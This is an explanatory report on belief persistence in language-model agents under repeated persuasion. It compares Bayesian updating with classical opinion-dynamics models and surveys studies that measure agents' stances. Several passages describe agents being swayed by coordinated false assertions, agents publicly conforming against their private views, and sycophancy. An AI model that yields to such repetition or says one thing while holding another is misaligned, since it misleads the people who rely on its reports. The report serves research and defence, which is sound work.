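# Opinion Dynamics and Belief Persistence in Language-Model Agents under Repeated Persuasion

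## Beliefs in language-model agents and how they are measured

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's views change as they influence one another. Its classical models represent each person's view as a number and each encounter as a rule that changes the number. Researchers now study large language models, the programs behind chatbots, in the same way. These programs produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one). Some simulations use them as stand-ins for human debaters, and some products have several models check one another's answers. In both settings, the models read arguments and change their stated positions, sometimes because an argument was good and sometimes only because a claim was repeated.

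A *language-model agent* is a language model plus the software around it, which gives it tasks, messages and tool results and keeps a record between steps. The agent's position on a question can be stored in three places. Training leaves a default position in the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that stay fixed once training ends. The *context window*, the text that the model reads before each reply, can hold a different position, introduced by an instruction to argue for one side, for example, or by an hour of someone else's arguments. Many agents also have an *external memory*, which consists of notes that the software saves and later copies back into the context.

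An agent's weights, context and memory can each change its position without the others. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, sorted by opinion, and the position its discussions converged on shifted to match. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, kept the weights fixed, sampled several lines of reasoning from one model on one case, then asked for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning was in the context. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that an agent can store an early error in memory as an assumption and later retrieve it as apparent confirmation. Clearing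 the conversation removes a position held only in the context, but not one saved in memory.

The meanings of several terms vary across this literature, so this report defines them here. A *belief* is the degree of support an agent gives a proposition, as measured or computed, with no claim about inner experience. A *stance* is a belief expressed as a single number on a scale from opposition to support, and a *stance probe* is a fixed question put to the agent repeatedly to obtain that number. *Repeated persuasion* means several attempts to move the same agent on the same proposition, with one argument or many. *Belief persistence* is how far a stance stays the same despite contrary arguments, further turns or a change of context. *Responsiveness* is how far and how fast a stance moves when new evidence arrives.

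Suppose an agent that supports compulsory voting has two separate conversations with an opponent. In the first, the opponent tells it five times that reluctant voters will tick boxes at random. In the second, the opponent raises that objection once and then four others: enforcement is expensive, fines fall hardest on the poor, some citizens abstain on grounds of conscience, and higher turnout has not changed policy where governments have made voting compulsory. Both conversations contain five hostile messages, but the fifth message adds almost nothing in the first conversation and may give the agent new information in the second.

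### Bayesian updating and log odds

Bayes' theorem makes the difference exact. Let *H* be the proposition that compulsory voting improves government. The odds of *H* are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A piece of evidence multiplies those odds by its *likelihood ratio*: how probable the evidence is if *H* is true, divided by how probable it is if *H* is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

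$$\log\frac{P(H\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(\neg H\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}=\log\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}+\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(e_k\mid H)}{P(e_k\mid \neg H)}$$

The left side is the agent's *log odds* after *n* pieces of evidence, and the right side is its starting log odds plus one term for each piece. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) uses the same sum to monitor whether a model's reasoning is still on track. The formula holds only if the pieces of evidence are independent given whether *H* is true.

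Suppose the agent starts out 80 per cent confident in *H*, or odds of 4 to 1, and each objection is half as likely to come up if *H* is true as if it is false. Each objection then subtracts 0.69 from the natural log odds.

| What the agent receives | Log odds | Probability of *H* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1.39 | 80% |
| One objection | 0.69 | 67% |
| The same objection five times, correctly treated as one | 0.69 | 67% |
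| Five independent objections | −2.08 | 11% |
| The same objection five times, wrongly treated as five | −2.08 | 11% |

The last two rows end at the same number, so the final stance alone does not show whether the agent weighed five arguments or gave in to just one.

Real cases are less clear-cut than those in the table. Five objections in different words may all rest on one premise, in which case 11 per cent is too low. A repeated claim can also add new evidence if the people making it reached it independently, but opponents can fake this independence. Li and colleagues describe a seller who controls a group of bidding agents, so that a buyer sees many apparently independent signs of demand although nobody has learned anything new about the goods.

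Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested how closely models follow the rule. In a typical item, they compared the probabilities a model assigned to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as a speaker's favourite author, before and after telling it that the speaker likes reading social observers. Expected and observed changes correlated positively in every model, and more strongly in larger ones, but every model moved less than the theorem requires. Perfect updating gives a slope of 1, and the best slope in their table of results was 0.48. At that slope, five independent objections would leave the voting agent near 43 per cent instead of 11. The figure is not a reliable measure of how stubborn a current assistant is, because they studied only models without chat training, up to about 14 billion parameters, and they suspect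 that part of the shortfall arises because the clues are unlikely strings of text.

### Ways of measuring a stance

The most direct way to measure an agent's belief is to ask it for a number. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, ask for a choice between two opposed statements and for a rating from 0 to 100; some studies of agent networks use a seven-point probability scale. There is decent evidence that such answers are informative. Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains (kidney-disease screening, the deception game Werewolf, and forecasts of social-science experiments) and fitted one hidden number per case to all the answers. A single stated probability recovered over 90 per cent of the hidden number's predictive performance in the best models, but much less in weak ones. Yamin,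 Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked for probabilities and for decisions in separate conversations about medical diagnoses. The decisions carried some information about the true diagnosis that the stated probabilities lacked, though only a little in the strongest models. Neither study had an opponent trying to change the model's mind, so neither shows that stated probabilities remain as informative under persuasion.

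The wording of evidence affects the probability a model reports. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models one new sentence that made a hypothesis more or less likely, introduced either by "Here is something else you learned" or by "Someone said that". In all 15 model configurations, the reported probability moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. In 13 of them it moved further under the first wording, by 2 to 9 points. Some discount for hearsay is sensible, but it would not explain why the second wording also produced more movement in the *wrong* direction in many configurations. Jhang also found that answers crowd at the ends of the scale, where an agent that already reports 100 per cent cannot register a further argument in favour. Requesting five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the number of extreme answers in every configuration, but in most of them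 it also reduced the measured movement.

A second method measures stance from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, rather than from the answer it prints. Brockers and colleagues offer the agent five options from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) and average them, weighting each by its probability. If the model puts 0.1 on 0, 0.6 on +1 and 0.3 on +2, the stance is 1.2. They also compute the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, because a stance of 0 can mean either settled neutrality or an even split between the two extremes. They ask every question twice, once with the statement negated, because some models lean towards "agree" whatever the statement. The software discards each query afterwards so that measuring the stance does not alter the debate.

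This method measures only the answer slot, so it misses reservations that would have appeared in a longer reply. It also yields a different quantity from asking the model. In a test on 200 professional texts, *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.885 for readings taken from the probabilities of candidate phrases and 0.815 for readings the model printed. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that even for identical answers, which method looks better can depend on how the comparison is run. A stance of 0.6 in one study may therefore not be comparable to a stance of 0.6 in another.

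Researchers who have only a transcript can use another model, a *judge*, to score what each agent wrote. (The Belief Engine, a debate simulator, instead computes the stance outside the language model.) A judge can be fairly reliable about text, but what agents write publicly differs from the answers they give privately. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran ten-agent discussions in which up to three agents kept asserting a false answer. After each round, they questioned the others through a separate call that no other agent could see. When three agents asserted the false answer, the others gave it privately in 51.6 per cent of turns and endorsed it publicly in 19.7 per cent. A second judge from another model family agreed with the first on 87.5 per cent of a sample of private answers, so labelling error does not explain the gap.

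*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports the opposite pattern: 64 to 94 per cent of dissenting agents publicly went along with a position they opposed in private. The paper assigned the agents' private views in advance, so it measured the gap between an instruction and a public message. Huang and colleagues let the private answers change, and the discussion changed them. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to.

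The remaining method uses the model's *activations*, the numbers each of its layers produces as it processes text. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a weighted sum of these numbers. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) trained one on a small Llama model's activations for about 100 successful and 100 failed persuasion dialogues, all synthetic, then applied it after every turn of new conversations. The probe detected when a person refused to donate to charity, but its output also jumped towards "persuaded" when the same person closed with "Have a nice day!" The score from a second probe, for agreeableness, dropped at a clarifying question, as if asking for information were resistance. The activations came from a model that processed the transcript but took no part in the conversation, so the probe measured signs of persuasion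 in the text, much as a judge does, rather than the state of whoever was being persuaded.

Reading the agent's activations avoids that problem but introduces others. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations of Gemma 3 that separated true from false answers, then replayed a conversation in which the model claims to be conscious. The direction reversed for questions on that topic, so false answers scored as true, while the readings for basic science questions didn't change. A probe that works at the start of a debate may therefore mislabel the very proposition being debated by the end.

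### What a changed sentence can mean

Suppose the voting agent, after the fifth hostile message, writes that compulsory voting may go too far. The objections may have convinced it, in the sense that they now affect everything it does, or it may be going along with its opponent. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, and had scripted peers insist on Rome without mentioning Spain. In three of the four models, agents that gave in still carried a clear internal trace of the original country when they stated the peers' answer. Ni and Zou call this a represented premise rather than a belief. This caution is justified because the model can work out Spain from the question alone, so the trace does not prove that it still disagrees.

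A change in measured belief may also reflect a change in the role the model is playing. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming consciousness and the other denying it, the factuality readings swung back and forth with each change of speaker. The model received no evidence between those turns, but it was completing a different speaker's part.

An agent's answer can also change because the experimenter altered the prompt in a way that seemed harmless. Ni and Zou replaced an agent's own earlier answer with the words "(answer submitted)". The rate at which the smallest Qwen model gave in to three peers rose from 8 to 89 per cent, even though the peers' messages were unchanged.

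Geng and colleagues had models debate moral and safety questions for ten rounds and then perform tasks in which each available choice implied a side. GPT-5 changed 54.7 per cent of its stated positions and 40.6 per cent of its choices, while Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9 per cent of its stated positions and 40.0 per cent of its choices. Neither measure can therefore replace the other, and neither shows whether the arguments justified the change. *BASIL* (2025), a study of sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user), addresses that question by eliciting the model's own prior and likelihoods, deriving the answer that Bayes' rule implies, and judging the model's updates against it. The two conversations about compulsory voting offer a cruder test. An agent that responds to evidence should move further after five different objections than after one objection repeated five times, a difference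 that politeness alone does not predict.

### The dispute over the word "belief"

Some philosophers and computer scientists think the word "belief" is wrong for language models. Murray Shanahan argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a simple question-answering program built on a language model does not, properly speaking, have beliefs, because it does not share the world in which people check claims. He thought the idea at least made sense for larger systems that contain a model. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, suggest that an internal state may not count as a belief if it does not guide behaviour consistently from one prompt to the next. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four tests for whether an internal state is belief-like: it should be accurate, cohere with related states, work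 uniformly across subjects, and be used when the model produces its output.

On the other side, *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a "modest inflationism", which holds that models can have beliefs in a lean sense, as states that play the right functional role without the experience that accompanies human beliefs. Smolin and Wilder set aside the metaphysical question and treat belief as a hypothesis to be judged by how well it predicts behaviour. Their results weaken the stability objection for strong models. Weak models behaved differently when the same decision was presented as a bet, a probability threshold or a table of costs, but these effects largely vanished in the strongest model they examined. However, their tasks were single decisions, so they did not test whether an agent's state guides its behaviour consistently through forty turns of argument. The reversals that Lampinen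 and colleagues found are a reason not to assume that it does.

Researchers can measure beliefs in language-model agents without deciding whether the agents really believe anything. Li and colleagues use "belief" as an engineering term for a commitment that a system stores, updates and acts on, and they expressly make no claim that models believe things as people do.

### Stability against correction

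An agent must be able to change its beliefs to be corrected, but if it always changes them, it can be persuaded of anything. Huang and colleagues measured how a single agent repeating a falsehood affected the others in a discussion. At the end, 44.8 per cent of the others gave the false answer privately, against 0.6 per cent when there was no attacker. Making every update smaller would weaken the influence of sound arguments as well as empty repetition. For example, halving each evidence term in the log-odds formula also halves the effect of the sound objection to compulsory voting. To resist repetition and still respond fully to sound arguments, an agent must tell the two apart.

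Li and colleagues propose to build the distinction into the software. Their system would explicitly record each belief's strength, uncertainty, supporting evidence, source reliability, and exposure to manipulation. A filter would reject any large change in belief that rests on emotional framing with little evidence. A gate would multiply the influence of agreement among other agents by a number between 0 and 1, which would fall when the agreeing sources are coordinated or lack evidence. Five objections with separate grounds would count nearly in full, far more than five copies of one objection from a single campaign.

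A prototype cut the share of unsafe responses on a test of deceptive images and text from 67.9 to 8.2 per cent, while wrongly blocking 1 per cent of harmless cases. This is encouraging for defence against attacks, but it is little evidence of how the prototype would handle a contested question such as compulsory voting, where the hard part is recognising a good argument from an unwelcome source. Li and colleagues concede that the extra layer may be brittle in short or harmless exchanges, that such filters can block too much, and that a record of which beliefs are easiest to shift would help a manipulator. The design also relies on a language model to turn each message into an entry in the record, so if that model mistakes a paraphrase for a new argument, the record will list it as new.

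## Classical models of repeated influence

Statisticians, sociologists and economists built the classical models of opinion dynamics to describe people. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) tested which of these models suit language-model agents. They had agents post messages to one another, converted each post into a stance between −1 and 1, and looked for the equations that best reproduced how the stances changed. The candidate equations make very different predictions about someone who hears the same view repeatedly.

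### Averaging and stubbornness

In the simplest model, which Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person's new stance is a weighted average of their own stance and the stances they have just heard:

$$z_i(t+1)=\sum_j W_{ij}\,z_j(t)$$

Here $z_i(t)$ is person *i*'s stance after round *t*, and $W_{ij}$ is the weight that *i* gives to *j*. Each person's weights add up to 1 and stay the same from round to round.

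Three people are discussing compulsory voting. Ana starts in favour at 0.8, Ben against at −0.6, and Carl mildly in favour at 0.4. Ana and Carl each talk to Ben but not to each other. In each round, everyone moves to the average of their own stance and the stances of the people they talk to. After one round, Ana is at (0.8 − 0.6)/2 = 0.1, Carl is at (0.4 − 0.6)/2 = −0.1, and Ben is at (0.8 − 0.6 + 0.4)/3 = 0.2. With repeated rounds, all three converge to about 0.09.

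Real groups often fail to agree. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's model of 1990 allows for this by mixing each person's starting stance back in at every round:

$$z_i(t+1)=(1-\lambda_0)\sum_j W_{ij}\,z_j(t)+\lambda_0\,z_i(0)$$

The number $\lambda_0$, between 0 and 1, sets how stubborn people are. At 0 the equation is DeGroot's, and at 1 nobody changes their stance. The table gives the stances of Ana, Ben and Carl, in that order, under both models.

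| Round | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen, $\lambda_0$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80, −0.60, 0.40 | 0.80, −0.60, 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.10, 0.20, −0.10 | 0.24, 0.04, 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.15, 0.07, 0.05 | 0.27, −0.05, 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.11, 0.09, 0.06 | 0.25, −0.03, 0.10 |
| Eventually | 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.24, −0.04, 0.11 |

The gap between the models widens when one side never gives way. A *committed agent* has a fixed stance and tries to move others. Suppose that Ana, starting again at 0.8, now hears only a committed opponent at −1, to whom she gives a weight of 1/4. Under DeGroot's rule she is at 0.35 after one message and −0.57 after five, and she gets as close to −1 as anyone likes if the opponent keeps talking. With a Friedkin–Johnsen pull of 0.2 she is at 0.44 after one message and −0.03 after five, and she never falls below −0.10. The pull stops sheer persistence from winning her over completely.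 However, the equation contains nothing about the opponent's reasons, so an opponent with conclusive evidence would get no further than −0.10 either. (A Bayesian agent that gradually forgets evidence, but not its prior, can show the same kind of pull.)

For language models, Probine and colleagues add another pull, towards a fixed position *b* that comes from training:

$$z_i(t+1)=\lambda_{\text{avg}}\sum_j W_{ij}\,z_j(t)+\lambda_0\,z_i(0)+\lambda_b\,b$$

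The three $\lambda$ weights add up to 1. The position *b* is close in meaning to the *model prior*, the stance a model takes with no persona, history or discussion in its context. It need not match the agent's starting stance. If an agent is instructed to oppose compulsory voting but the underlying model leans in favour, $\lambda_0$ holds the agent near opposition while $\lambda_b$ draws it towards support. The agent can then drift towards support even if nobody in the discussion argues for it, so an experimenter needs a run without a persuader before attributing the drift to persuasion. In the networks that Probine and colleagues simulated, the $\lambda_b$ term improved the fit considerably.

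### Ignoring distant views

In DeGroot's model, listeners give an opponent the same weight however far apart their views are. In *bounded-confidence* models, people average only with those whose stance is within a set distance of their own. Suppose the limit is 0.4, a fifth of the scale. If Ana and Carl could talk, they would both settle at 0.6. Ben, at −0.6, would neither influence them nor be influenced by them, however often they all repeated their views.

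A large population under this rule breaks up into clusters whose members agree with each other and ignore people in other clusters, but these clusters are fragile. Mäs and Flache (2013), in *Differentiation without Distancing*, simulated the same 20 per cent limit, except that a person outside the limit still had influence with a probability of 1 per cent. Clusters still formed, but in the long run they drifted together.

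The rule is also vulnerable to a patient persuader. Suppose Ana gives a weight of one half to any view she accepts. A persuader who immediately states a position of −1 has no effect on her. One who always states a position 0.4 below her current stance moves her by 0.2 each time, taking her from 0.8 to −0.2 in five messages. A sharp limit therefore protects against repetition of a distant position but does little against gradual persuasion. It also shuts out an honest opponent whose evidence supports a distant conclusion.

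Probine and colleagues use a softer version in which influence fades with distance instead of stopping. They multiply each weight by $e^{-\gamma|z_i-z_j|}$ and rescale the results to sum to 1. With $\gamma$ = 3, someone 1.4 away has about a twentieth of the influence of someone 0.4 away. This tendency to favour similar people is called *homophily*.

### When the second attempt moves opinion more than the first

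If influence fades with distance, the first message from a distant persuader may do little except bring the listener close enough for the second to work. Allahverdyan and Galstyan (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, derive this effect from a model in which an opinion is a set of probabilities, one for each possible answer. Let $p_k$ be the listener's probability for answer *k* and $q_k$ the persuader's. The listener first mixes the two, keeping a weight of $\varepsilon$ on their own view. Then they pull the mixture back towards what they already thought, by multiplying it by their old probability and taking the square root:

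$$p_k^{\text{new}}\;\propto\;\sqrt{p_k\,\big[\varepsilon\,p_k+(1-\varepsilon)\,q_k\big]}$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Persuasion moves a listener whose opinion partly overlaps with the persuader's, but not one who already agrees exactly with the persuader or whose opinion has no overlap with the persuader's.

Allahverdyan and Galstyan prove that if the persuader keeps stating the same opinion, the listener's opinion converges to it, provided that every $p_k$ and $q_k$ is above zero and $\varepsilon$ is strictly between 0 and 1. An answer the listener has ruled out completely stays ruled out, however often the persuader recommends it. A higher $\varepsilon$ makes convergence slower.

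Their example has three possible answers. The listener gives them probabilities of 98, 1 and 1 per cent, the persuader gives them 1, 1 and 98, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. The table shows the change in opinion after each of the first four messages, measured by the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical opinions to 1 for opinions with no overlap, and by the total probability that moves from one answer to another.

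| After message | Listener's original favourite | Persuader's favourite | Hellinger distance moved | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 0.146 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 73% | 25% | 0.157 | 0.164 |
| 3 | 56% | 42% | 0.130 | 0.172 |
| 4 | 42% | 57% | 0.103 | 0.144 |

The second message has the largest effect by the Hellinger distance, and the third does by the other measure. The first message raises the probability of the persuader's favourite answer from 1 to 9 per cent, so that answer loses much less when the listener next multiplies by their old probability. A later message has the largest effect only if the two opinions start far apart. When they start closer together, the first message moves the listener most and each later one moves them less.

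In experiments on repeated persuasion, the effect of one message is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of five. A larger shift in stance after the second message also does not prove that it contained a better argument, since every message in this example is the same.

Allahverdyan and Galstyan offer their rule as an alternative to Bayes' theorem, which they consider unsuitable for persuasion. They point out that a listener who keeps applying the theorem to the same message ends up certain, even if the persuader is only 70 per cent sure. This objection applies only to a listener who counts one message many times. They also object that a Bayesian may revise their opinion on meeting someone who holds exactly the same one. But that can be reasonable, because if two people have each reached 80 per cent confidence from separate evidence, their combined evidence may justify more than 80 per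 cent.

The order of messages also matters in the model. A listener who is evenly split between answers A and B, and who hears first from a persuader certain of B and then from one certain of A, ends up 52.7 per cent in favour of A. The later persuader has slightly more influence, although both are equally confident and the listener gives them equal weight. People often show this *recency effect* when questioned soon afterwards, but after a longer delay the first message tends to have more influence. Allahverdyan and Galstyan acknowledge that their model cannot reproduce that reversal because it has no long-term memory.

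### Counting the same information twice

All these rules describe how far repetition moves people, but not whether it should. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, model people who fail to account for repetition in what they hear, which they call *persuasion bias*. This bias is one explanation for why people would follow DeGroot's rule.

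Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carl's starting stances are independent estimates of equal quality. The best combined estimate is then their plain mean, 0.2. In the first round of averaging, each person correctly combines everything they have heard, and Ben, who has heard everyone, reaches exactly 0.2. In the second round, Ben hears 0.1 from Ana and −0.1 from Carl. His own opening view makes up half of each number, but he treats both as new information and moves to 0.07, further from the best estimate than before. In the final consensus, Ben's opening view has a weight of 3/7 and the other two have 2/7 each. Ben's extra influence comes from his position between the others, since his information is no better than theirs.

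Ana could avoid the mistake. She knows that Ben's 0.2 is the mean of three numbers, two of which are her own 0.8 and his −0.6. The third must be 0.4, so the mean of all the evidence is 0.2, and she can stop updating at that value. But she must know who talks to whom and remember what everyone said earlier, which would be hard in a group of fifty.

DeMarzo and colleagues also find that people's views on many separate issues end up on a single left–right line. In the three-person example, any disagreement can be split into two patterns, one with Ana and Carl on opposite sides and one with Ben against the other two. Each round of averaging halves the first pattern and cuts the second to a sixth of its size. After a few rounds, almost all the remaining disagreement is between Ana and Carl, with Ben in the middle, on voting, taxes or anything else they discuss this way.

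However, repetition is sometimes real evidence. *Social Connectivity, Media Bias, and Correlation Neglect* (Denter, Dumav and Ginzburg, 2019) models voters who all read the same biased newspaper and each receive a piece of private information. They then share what they know on social media, but overlook that some of it comes from the same source. A voter who hears from five friends gets five pieces of evidence if the friends pass on their private information, but only one if they all pass on the newspaper's report.

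Most cases fall somewhere between those two. Let *H* again be the proposition that compulsory voting improves government, and suppose that a person who looks into the matter alone would raise a particular objection with a probability of 0.4 if *H* is true and 0.8 if it is false. One such objection halves the odds of *H*. Now a second person raises the same objection, but there is a probability *c* that they merely copied the first. The likelihood ratio of the second message is

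$$\frac{c+(1-c)\times 0.4}{c+(1-c)\times 0.8}$$

If copying is impossible, the ratio is 0.5 and the second message counts in full. If *c* is 0.5, the ratio is 0.78, and the message counts for a little over a third as much on the log-odds scale. If *c* is 0.9, it counts for about 6 per cent as much, and if *c* is 1, it counts for nothing. A repeated claim is evidence to the extent that the person repeating it could have reached a different conclusion. The wording of the message may not reveal this, so a listener who has forgotten where each message came from has little basis for judging it.

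### Exchanging arguments with a limited memory

In another family of models, people exchange arguments instead of averaging their opinions. In Mäs and Flache's version, each agent remembers a fixed number *S* of arguments, each worth +1 or −1, and the agent's stance is their average. At each step, an agent meets a partner, usually one with a similar stance, and adopts one of the partner's arguments at random. An argument that is new to the agent goes to the top of a list ordered by recency, and the least recent one drops out. If the agent already has the argument, it moves to the top and nothing drops out.

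In this model, repeating an argument that an agent still remembers does not change its stance. An agent with six arguments for compulsory voting starts with a stance of 1. One objection pushes out the oldest supporting argument, and the stance falls to (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Repeating that objection four times leaves the stance at 0.67, although it delays the agent's forgetting of the objection. Five different objections would push out five supporting arguments and lower the stance to −0.67.

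Two agents who agree can also make each other more extreme, which cannot happen when agents only average their opinions. Mäs and Flache started 100 agents at a stance of 0, each with five arguments on each side drawn at random from a pool of 60. Under strong homophily, the group had split almost completely into camps at −1 and 1 after about 30,000 meetings. The agents initially differed only in which arguments they remembered, so a stance probe at the start would have shown no differences between them.

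In Mäs and Flache's model, groups polarise only when homophily is strong. They simulated 20 agents, each remembering six arguments, 500 times at each of nine levels of homophily from 0 to 8. Below level 3 every run ended in consensus, at level 3 one run ended in a complete split, and above that splits became steadily more common. Shorter memories also produced more polarisation, because an agent with a long memory keeps a counterargument for longer, and its more moderate opinion in the meantime brings it into contact with the other side.

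Mäs and Flache then tested argument exchange on 96 people in a laboratory and found that it could push groups' opinions further apart. But they kept every argument on screen after a participant received it, so that nobody would forget any. The experiment therefore supports argument exchange but did not test their rule for forgetting.

That rule matters, as Singer, Bramson and colleagues (2018), in *Rational social and political polarization*, found when they compared three ways of forgetting. Their agents hold reasons of different strengths and believe whatever the total supports. When an agent's memory overflows, it drops a reason at random, or the weakest reason, or the weakest reason against the view that all its reasons together support. Singer and colleagues call the last rule *coherence-minded*. Here is how it works for an agent called Ada, who can remember four reasons:

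1. Ada has reasons of strength 6 and 7 for a proposition and of strength 6 and 8 against it. The totals are 13 and 14, so she disbelieves it by 1.
2. She hears a new reason of strength 5 in favour. For a moment she holds all five, the totals are 18 and 14, and she believes the proposition by 4.
3. She now has one reason too many. Since her reasons favour the proposition, she looks only at those against it, and drops the weaker one, of strength 6.
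4. She is left with 18 in favour and 8 against, and believes the proposition by 10.

If Ada had dropped her weakest reason regardless of which side it supported, she would have lost the new one and gone back to disbelief. Singer and colleagues use this to argue that the coherence-minded rule is rational, because Ada shouldn't adopt a policy that will leave her less informed and, by her current view, wrong. They also stress that, unlike a biased reader, she weighs the new reason fairly before deciding what to forget.

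Suppose Ada next hears another reason of strength 5, this time against the proposition. The totals become 18 and 13, so she still believes it, and she drops the new reason because it is the weakest opposing one. It has no lasting effect, although a reason of the same strength for the other side changed her mind a moment ago. Only a single opposing reason stronger than 10 would now change it back. Ada weighs each new reason fairly when she hears it, but her memory accumulates one side's reasons, and which side depends partly on the order in which she heard the reasons.

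Singer and colleagues simulated groups of 50 agents who could each remember seven of 500 possible reasons, with one agent at a time sharing a reason with everybody. Agents who dropped the weakest reason converged on the same set after 794 steps on average, and agents who forgot at random did so after 3,633. Agents with unlimited memory eventually converged too, after about 61,000 steps. Only 36 of 1,000 coherence-minded groups converged, and most of the others split into two camps, each with its own set of reasons. Giving the agents new reasons from outside at every step made the disagreement worse, so that none of 1,000 coherence-minded groups converged.

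The result does not depend on a memory as small as seven reasons out of 500. Coherence-minded agents who could remember half of 100 reasons still polarised in 68 per cent of runs, and in 82 per cent with outside evidence.

### From numbers to text

To fit averaging models to agents that write, researchers first have to turn text into numbers. Probine and colleagues score each post by its similarity to a reference text for the proposition minus its similarity to one against it. An agent that posts nothing in a given period keeps its previous score. Models fitted to such scores can separate influences that are hard to tell apart by reading transcripts. For example, a pull to the starting stance and a pull to the model prior look identical if every agent starts at the model prior, so Probine and colleagues gave their agents five different starting positions from −1 to 1.

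The fitted values reflect the simulation setup as well as the model. In these simulations, the software reminds each agent of its initial opinion every time the agent writes a post. Some of the measured stubbornness must come from that reminder, and without it, agents might have a much smaller $\lambda_0$.

A model can also fit a curve well without identifying its cause. If an agent's stance falls over the first few hostile messages and then levels off, Friedkin and Johnsen's equation can explain the pattern, but so can *novelty weighting*, which means counting an argument for less, or not at all, when it resembles one already counted. The two explanations make different predictions when the opponent offers a new argument without changing position. The equation represents the opponent's stance but not the opponent's arguments, so the agent's stance should stay level, whereas an agent that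 had merely stopped counting repeats should move again.

Argument-exchange models are closer to what text agents do because they distinguish one objection repeated five times from five different objections. They give each argument its own number, so the agents never need to recognise a paraphrase. Singer and colleagues' agents also cannot challenge a reason or show that it rests on a mistake, although much written debate consists almost entirely of doing so.

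A context window that discards its oldest messages resembles Mäs and Flache's recency rule, except that a repeated argument takes up extra room in the window, which it does not in their model. An opponent who repeats one point often enough can therefore push an agent's own earlier arguments out of the window, even if the agent gives the repeats no weight as evidence.

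## Bayesian models with and without forgetting

In Friedkin and Johnsen's equation, a stubborn person's starting stance keeps pulling them back, but the equation doesn't explain why. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) derive the same pull from Bayesian updating with an imperfect memory. Their "Bayesian Chronicle Agents" store each belief outside the language model, which only puts the belief into words and judges how strongly other agents' words support the proposition.

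### A belief made of counts

The model represents an agent's evidence with two *pseudo-counts*, $\alpha$ for the proposition and $\beta$ against it, as if the agent had already seen that many pieces of evidence on each side. The agent's belief is the share in favour, $b=\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The starting counts, $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$, add up to the *prior strength* $\kappa$, the amount of evidence the starting belief is equivalent to. An agent with starting counts of 2 and 2 and another with 8 and 8 both begin at 0.5, but one fully supportive comment raises the first agent's belief to $3/5 = 0.60$ and the second's to $9/17 \approx 0.53$.

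When an agent speaks, the belief passes through text in three steps:

1. The software converts the speaker's belief into one of nine phrases, such as "genuinely torn and balanced". A language model receives the phrase and writes a comment of one or two sentences without mentioning any numbers.
2. A separate call to a language model, the *appraiser*, reads the comment and returns a number *e* between 0 and 1 for how strongly it supports the proposition.
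3. Every listener updates both counts:

$$\alpha\leftarrow\alpha_0+\gamma(\alpha-\alpha_0)+w\,e,\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta_0+\gamma(\beta-\beta_0)+w\,(1-e)$$

Here *w* is the weight of one comment, which Akbar and colleagues set to 1 throughout. At each update, the *forgetting factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the weight of past evidence but not the starting counts. At $\gamma$ = 1 the agent forgets nothing. At 0.7, a comment keeps 49 per cent of its weight two comments later and less than 3 per cent after ten.

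This rule treats a comment as a sample of opinion and ignores the argument in it. A listener at 0.9 who hears a comment rated 0.7 becomes less confident, even though the comment was in favour. Two speakers at 0.8 with separate evidence cannot raise a listener above 0.8. (The Belief Engine, by contrast, adds log odds.) The rule also gives five copies of one objection the same weight as five different objections.

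### Why perfect memory ends in agreement

Let *n* be the listener's total count, $\alpha+\beta$, before a comment, and $b_0$ the starting belief. Dividing the new $\alpha$ by the new total gives the new belief as a weighted average of three numbers:

$$b'=\frac{\gamma n\,b+(1-\gamma)\kappa\,b_0+w\,e}{\gamma n+(1-\gamma)\kappa+w}$$

The three numbers are the current belief, the starting belief and the comment just heard. At $\gamma$ = 1 the middle term vanishes, so nothing pulls the agent back to its starting belief. That belief then counts only as the first part of a running total, and its share after *t* comments of weight 1 is $\kappa/(\kappa+t)$. For a stubborn agent with $\kappa$ = 16, the share is 62 per cent after 10 comments and 4 per cent after 380.

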